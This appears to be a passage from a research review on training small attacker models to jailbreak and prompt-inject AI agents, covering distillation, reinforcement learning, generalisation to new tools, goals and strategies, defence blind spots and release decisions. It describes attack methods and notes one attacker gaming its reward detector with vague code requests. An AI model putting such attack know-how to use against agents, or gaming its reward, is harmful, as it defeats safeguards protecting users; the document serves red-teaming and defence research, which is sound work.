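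*Cell-o1* (2025), a study of reasoning about biological cells, found that a model without prior examples made almost no progress in RL because it kept producing badly formatted or wrong answers and earned no reward. Training it first on a teacher's structured reasoning let it produce enough correct answers to learn from. But many of its early failures were formatting errors, which examples can easily correct, whereas an attacker facing Terra can write a well-formed attack and still fail every time.

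*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined both remedies in a 7-billion-parameter attacker. The attacker first imitated 2,000 examples of attacks with written reasoning, and later trained on deliberately weakened versions of its target, from weakest to strongest. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, it averaged 65.2 per cent, against 55.9 for a version that skipped the examples. It still needed the weakened targets after learning from the examples, because without them its rewards stayed sparse and did not rise steadily. The examples were weaker than SIRAJ's because the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reasoning itself, without a large teacher.

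*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with a larger teacher. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 10,000 adversarial tasks for agents and explained how it had constructed each one. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, was trained on this material with SFT, then with RL against another copy of Qwen3-8B that was learning to defend itself. The table gives the attacker's success rates on three targets.

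| Target | After SFT (%) | After SFT and RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before it learned to defend itself | 55.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5 | 12.3 | 22.5 |

After imitation alone, the student succeeded in 12.3 per cent of attempts against GPT-5. If that chance applied equally to every case, 73 per cent of groups of ten attempts would contain both successes and failures, which is ample for RL. Training against a model of its own size then nearly doubled the student's success rate against GPT-5, even though that training did not use GPT-5.

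This is encouraging, but GPT-5 is an easier target than Terra, and the attacker had more freedom than in a prompt injection. It wrote the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' results, whereas an attacker using prompt injection controls only a piece of outside material. Wang and colleagues also give no rate for Qwen3-8B before SFT, so the 12.3 per cent may partly reflect skill the model already had.

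A more basic obstacle to using distillation on the strongest targets is that SIRAJ's method keeps only the teacher's successful attacks, so a teacher that never succeeds supplies no examples. The tester could collect examples on a weaker target, but in the curriculum study, the attacker that practised on a very weak model became good at attacks that Luna blocked. A student that imitates such attacks could have the same problem, so the tester would still need to choose the teacher's target carefully.

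Another possible way to begin is to give partial credit to attacks that nearly work. *Learning to Inject* (2026) warns that this is difficult for prompt injection, because a target that seems more willing to comply may still not make the required tool call.

Training a small attacker on written reasoning might help it in a way that training on finished attacks cannot. The SIRAJ student learned to diagnose a failed attack before revising it, which could be most useful when nearly every attack fails. The attacker in the curriculum study wrote its ten attempts independently, without feedback on why earlier ones had failed.

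A first test would not require RL against the hard target. A tester could train a 4-billion-parameter student on a teacher's four-part summaries, collected from attacks on a moderately robust model, and run it 1,800 times against Terra on the same GitHub cases. A second student, trained on the same attacks without the summaries, would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples. The curriculum study provides two baselines for comparison, zero successes for the attacker that could not learn and about 34 for the one that could.

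## Does the attacker work on tools, goals and attacks it was not trained on?

A tester seldom needs to attack the same agents that the attacker trained on. The next product will have other tools and run on a newer model, and its developer may already have fixed the faults that the attacker can find. Some of these changes are harder for an attacker than others. For example, an appeal to urgency may work as well on a banking agent as on an email agent, but an agent that has learned to ignore urgency needs a different attack.

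| What is new | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| The agent's tools | Zhou and colleagues, on agents with some or only new tools |
| The target model | Zhou and colleagues, on two other OpenAI models; the curriculum study, on six models |
| Instructions to put safety first | Zhou and colleagues, on two models |
| More rewrites than in training | Zhou and colleagues, on GPT-5 |
| The goal of the attack | Padmakumar and colleagues, mainly on goals involving code |
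| The setting | The curriculum study and GPT-Red, with results that vary widely by setting |
| The attack strategy | No direct test of the SIRAJ student |

### New tools

Zhou and colleagues divided their 16 test agents into four groups of four. The agents in one group had also appeared in training. The other three groups contained new agents that had only familiar tools, a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tools, or only unfamiliar tools. Training raised the student's success rate in all four groups. For agents with only unfamiliar tools, the gain was 18.7 percentage points, a little under three-quarters of the student's average gain in the main tests. This was the only group in which the student did worse than R1.

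Each group has only about 48 refused cases. The 16 agents share a sample of 384 seed test cases, so a group of four agents has about 96, and GPT-5-mini refused about half of the sample. On 48 cases, a gain of 18.7 points is nine extra successes, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The student's shortfall against R1 could easily be chance, since even a 15-point gap would be within the normal range of sampling error.

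If the comparison pools all five combinations of model and instructions, each group has about 250 refusals and the gain is much more certain. The comparison would still include just four agents, so one agent with unusually easy test cases could noticeably change its group's result.

The student could plausibly do worse on unfamiliar tools. An attacker rewriting a test case often has to invent a believable email, web page or record for the tool to return. R1 has far more general knowledge to draw on, while the student may depend more on the kinds of record it saw in training.

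The unfamiliar tools were also fairly similar to the familiar ones, because both sets came from the same benchmark. A company's own software could differ much more from the training tools than a calendar or web shop left out of the training data does.

### New targets, safety instructions and extra rewrites

The student trained only against GPT-5-mini, and its success rate against that model rose by 23.8 points. The rate also rose by 28.8 points against GPT-5 and 27.5 against o4-mini, so the student clearly learned more than how to attack one model. However, all three are OpenAI models that probably had similar safety training, so they may share weaknesses. The attacker in the curriculum study is better evidence of transfer because it succeeded against models from several companies.

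The safety-first instructions cover the same seven kinds of harm as the tests. The agent must refuse a risky task, propose a safer one, or explain the risk and ask for consent. Training the attacker still added 20.7 points on GPT-5-mini and 28.1 on o4-mini under these instructions. The instructions are a fairly mild new defence, since a real developer might also use filters, compulsory confirmation or a model trained to resist attacks.

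When Zhou and colleagues allowed extra rewrites against GPT-5, the student's success rate rose, although it had to read longer histories than any in its SFT examples. Some of that rise would have happened even if the student had ignored the history, because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed.

### New goals

The SIRAJ tests include new goals only in a narrow sense. An agent with different tools can cause different specific outcomes, but the broad kinds of harm were the same as in training. The paper's introduction mentions generalisation to new types of risk, but the paper reports no results for a kind of harm that was excluded from training.

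Padmakumar and colleagues tested new goals directly. They took their goals from garak, an open-source program that looks for faults in language models. Most of the 15 training goals involve offensive text, such as insults, threats, slurs and sexual content. The six goals listed as held-out involve code: malware, code that exploits a web template tool to run commands on a server, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs in Python, Ruby or Rust that depend on packages that don't exist. (Criminals can publish malicious software under the name of an invented package.)

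For every goal, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's reply. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, received the goal with one example and one disguise, and wrote the attack. In the best training set-up, it earned a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output from which the software could not extract an attack.

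The researchers prepared the attacker's instructions for the held-out goals in the same way, but scored the replies with garak's detectors, which are mostly programs that search for patterns in text. The detectors played no part in the training, so an attacker would gain nothing on the held-out goals from having learned to fool its training judge.

| Attacker | Success on training goals (%) | Success on held-out goals (%) |
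|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 20.9 |
| Trained against Gemma-3-12B | 85.0 | 29.4 |
| Trained against Qwen3-8B | given by goal only | 37.8 |

The attacker trained against Gemma did best in validation, which used only the training goals. It gained 51 points on those goals but only 8.5 on the held-out ones. Different judges scored the two gains, so they are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. The attacker trained against another copy of Qwen3-8B gained 17 points on the held-out goals, so choosing an attacker by its success on the training goals missed the one that did better on new goals.

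Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. The researchers suspect overfitting after the first pass. A tester who wants an attacker that works on new goals should keep some goals out of training and use them to decide when to stop.

The averages hide large differences between goals, and they include zero scores that arose because the instructions did not match what the detector checked for. In one case, the detector checked for an image link that would leak data, but the instructions did not make clear that the target had to produce an image. If a third of the goals had this problem, the average gain on the others would be 12.7 points, compared with 8.5 across all goals, and the test would understate what the attacker had learned.

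The malware results are also uncertain, because the detector checks only whether a reply contains code, not whether the code is harmful. It can count a harmless script as a success, and it misses code in languages it doesn't recognise. In earlier experiments that used this detector as the reward, the attacker learned to ask for a vague script and got credit for whatever code came back. The researchers did not find this behaviour in samples from the attacker trained on many goals.

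The held-out goals are also less varied than they look, because three of the six are the same fault, inventing a package, in three programming languages. A target can do this while answering an innocent question, so skill at disguising harmful requests may not help much with those three.

The choice of training target also affected results on the training goals. On these goals, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, but this pattern did not hold for the held-out goals. In one set-up, the reward for variety raised success on the held-out goals and lowered it slightly on the training goals. In the set-up that had been best without this reward, adding it made training collapse. All of these results come from single training runs, so repeating them might change the ranking of the set-ups.

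The goals were new, but the larger model supplied the attacker with a way to disguise them each time. The untrained attacker had the same help, so the gain does come from RL. This shows that a small model can get better at applying a suggested disguise to an unfamiliar goal, but not that it can find a disguise on its own.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) reports similarly modest gains for a trained policy that steers attacks. The policy raised attack success on cybersecurity goals absent from its training from 51.0 to 57.3 per cent against Claude 3 Haiku, and by between 1 and 4 points against three other models.

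### Why new strategies are the hardest test

An attacker can often use an old strategy against a new tool or for a new goal. But after a developer trains an agent to resist known attacks, the old strategies stop working and the attacker has to find another. RL does little to prepare the attacker for this, because it rewards another success with a familiar strategy as much as the first success with a new one.

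All the evidence on the SIRAJ student comes from tests that gave it the same list of strategies as in training. The SFT examples came only from R1's successes against GPT-5-mini, so they would omit any strategy that fails on that model but works on others. GPT-5 wrote both the training and the test cases, which makes it more likely that whatever worked in training would also work in the tests.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, developed a way to measure whether an attacker has found new strategies or only new wording. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirected the target. The researchers turn these descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compress them into a small set of recurring strategies, which form the columns of a matrix **D**. For a new attack whose description is **x**, they find the weights **w** that minimise

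½‖**x** − **Dw**‖² + λ‖**w**‖₁.

The first term measures how much of the new description the known strategies do not reproduce. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which limits the explanation to a few strategies. A language model then reads the strategies with the largest weights and rates how completely they explain the attack. The final score runs from 0, for an unfamiliar strategy, to 1, for one the known strategies fully explain.

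He and colleagues used the score to study PISmith and RL-Hammer, the two attacker-training methods also used in the curriculum study. They checked how well each attacker's strategies explained ChatInject, a family of attacks that imitates conversation formatting and was not used in training. If an attacker keeps finding strategies that outsiders also use, the score should rise during training. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B as the target and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals, although PISmith continued to collect successful attacks.

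The researchers' own attacker earned an extra reward for successes that its known strategies could not explain. It eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. This is good evidence that an attacker's range depends on what it is rewarded for, but it covers only one unfamiliar family of attacks and relies on language models to describe and grade the strategies. SIRAJ's reward has no term for new strategies, so its student's range could also be limited.

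### A test that holds out whole families of strategies

Researchers could test the student on new strategies by removing related ones from its training as a group. SIRAJ's 13 strategies fall fairly naturally into four families:

- changes of wording, through technical terms, dialect, misspelling or word play;
- pressure, through urgency, emotion or forceful commands;
- added context and false authority;
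- framing the task as fiction, role-play, education or a hypothetical.

Holding out only urgency would be too easy a test, because the student could learn nearly the same thing from emotional pressure.

For each family, the researchers would train a student without any examples that use it. They would do best to collect new examples by running R1 again with the family removed from its list, and have someone check that the resulting attacks avoid it. Deleting examples from the existing data might leave too few, because R1 often combines strategies. Both rewrites in the published email example, for instance, used urgency and emotional pressure. On the earlier cost estimates, a new set of examples would cost about $260 to $1,740 for each family.

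The researchers should use only SFT at first, because an attacker trained with RL might rediscover the missing family. All the students should train on the same number of examples, so that the effect of a smaller training set is not mistaken for a failure to generalise.

At test time, the attackers would receive a description of the missing family and permission to use only those strategies. Let *A*₀ be the success rate of the untrained model under these instructions, *A*ₐ that of a student trained on all the families, and *A*ₕ that of the student trained without this one. The share of the benefit that carries over is

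(*A*ₕ − *A*₀) / (*A*ₐ − *A*₀).

If the three rates were 25, 50 and 35 per cent, for example, 40 per cent of the benefit would carry over. The comparison needs the untrained model because Qwen3-8B's general training must have included text about role-play and false authority, so no family would be completely new to it.

This would measure how well the student applies a strategy described to it. To test whether it can invent one, the researchers would have to give it no list of strategies and choose a target that resists every attack family the student was trained on. People would then read the successful attacks to see what worked.

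The test would need more cases than the main SIRAJ comparison. Measuring the difference between two students to within about five percentage points takes roughly 800 refused cases if success rates are near 50 per cent. The full set of 1,920 seed test cases would provide about 966 refusals from GPT-5-mini. At least some of the cases should come from people or a different model, since GPT-5 may tend to write tests that the same few strategies can break.

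### When failed attacks give false assurance

Suppose an agent is vulnerable to ten strategies, and the attacker uses only three of them. If the developer trains the agent until those three stop working, the attacker's measured success rate falls to zero, just as it would if the developer had removed all ten weaknesses. But anyone who uses one of the other seven strategies can still break the agent.

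A low attack success rate can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, including RL, automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

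AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Automated search raised the rate to 96 per cent. It also raised the rate against two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, from as low as 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automatic judge do not explain the increase.

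Most of the original tests used fixed lists of attacks or general methods that nobody had adapted to the defence. A trained attacker can write new attacks, but its parameters no longer change after training, so a new defence may block everything it tends to try. *Red-TTT* (2026) kept updating an attacker's parameters during each attack and reached an average success rate of 72.4 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for repeated sampling without updates. Both methods were allowed 120 attempts.

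Automated methods can also share blind spots that people do not have. On a selection of scenarios, the search method used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human testers succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people, because their competition had more than 500 participants and a scenario counted as a success if any one of them broke it. Counting this way is still relevant for a developer who wants to know whether an attack exists.

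Ordinary criminals might break the defences less often than these results show, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing and chose the method most likely to work on each defence. The results still imply that when an attacker fails to break a defence, the developer should report only that this particular attacker failed, and give its list of strategies and number of attempts. Before relying on the result, the developer should retrain the attacker against the defended agent and ask people to attack it as well.

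### Defences that inherit the attacker's blind spots

Developers also train the target on an attacker's successful attacks, so the attacker's limits can also limit the defence. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) explains that an attacker that repeats similar attacks gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from.

He and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against two small models, trained the models on the successful attacks, and then attacked them with three methods not used in the training. PISmith had succeeded on 68.8 per cent of the training tasks against Qwen3-4B, compared with 33.4 per cent for RL-Hammer. Against Llama-3.1-8B their rates were close, at 27.3 and 25.2 per cent. The table gives the success rate of whichever new method worked best against each defended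 model, with the number of successes out of 40 cases in brackets.

| Defended model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's attacks led to the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large, and the others amount to one or two cases. Even the first is only about 1.9 standard errors, so the experiment does not prove that a more successful attacker leads to a weaker defence. It does give reason to doubt that doubling the attacker's success rate will reliably improve the defence.

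In their earlier work on training agents to resist prompt injection, He and colleagues added RL-Hammer's attacks, which mostly followed two patterns, to a defender's training data. Afterwards, the success rate of one family of attacks that was absent from the training rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers present this as a failure to generalise, but the average success rate across all the unfamiliar fixed attacks was 19.6 per cent, compared with 33.3 for the undefended model. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the increase in that one family.

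Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, had more success with a defence against jailbreaks. Their attacker started with no example attacks and discovered its own through RL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the attacks that worked, then tested it on five families of attacks it had not been trained on. A score for how specific and convincing the harmful replies were fell by 43.2 per cent on average. An otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise in this way, which suggests that the first defender generalised because its training attacks were more varied.

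But the protection was uneven. Against PAIR, which revises its prompts after each refusal, the score fell by only 20 to 28 per cent. Translating requests into less common languages became more effective on one of the two test sets, although the score stayed low, rising from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. A set of ready-made role-play prompts still worked 27.8 per cent of the time. The defended model also became less useful, and its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

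A developer can use a small attacker to train a defence, but should test that defence with other attackers and report each family of attacks separately. Wallace and colleagues did part of this by keeping whole scenarios and classes of attack out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89 per cent in the best case.

### Misuse and the decision to release

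An attacker model that works on unfamiliar products is useful to both testers and criminals. A small one is particularly hard to control because it runs on a single graphics card, where no provider can see what it writes or suspend a user's account. Nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them.

Blind spots also matter much less to a criminal than to a tester, who needs to find as many of an agent's weaknesses as possible. A criminal could still steal many passwords using an attacker with only one effective trick, but that attacker would be a poor basis for a safety claim.

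The researchers who discuss this risk mostly favour openness. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods can also be misused, but believe that, on balance, access to them helps developers make safer systems. Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their results would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would go on using defences that only appear to work. The failure of so many published defences supports their argument, but it is weaker support for publishing a ready-to-use attacker, since developers can learn that a defence is broken without everyone having the means to break it.

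In practice, researchers have made different choices about what to publish.

| Study | What the researchers released or withheld |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Printed their prompts, strategy list, training settings and worked examples; announced no release of the trained student |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Printed their prompt templates and a few examples, some with dangerous parts removed; withheld the other generated attacks and replies |
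| Wallace and colleagues | Described the training and printed sample attacks; announced no release of GPT-Red in the main text |
| He and colleagues | Described the method; promised the code on publication |
| *Red-TTT* | Released the code publicly |

Keeping a trained model private offers limited protection if the paper explains how to make another. By the earlier estimates, someone with the right skills could reproduce the SIRAJ student for roughly $600 to $3,900 of computing. Withholding the model still hinders people who could easily run a finished model but lack the skills to train one.

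The risk of releasing an attacker also depends on what people can already do without it. R1's weights are public, and R1 with the four headings attacks about as well as the student. Releasing the student would therefore make such attacks cheaper and easier to run, but not much more effective. By contrast, the small attacker in the curriculum study had no success against two GPT-5.6 models before training, so its trained weights would give a criminal an ability that the public version lacks. The case for restricting access is stronger for that attacker, particularly because it also works on models it never trained on.

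Publishing individual attacks carries a separate risk because customers may keep using older models after the developer fixes the newest one. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks on a range of GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions.
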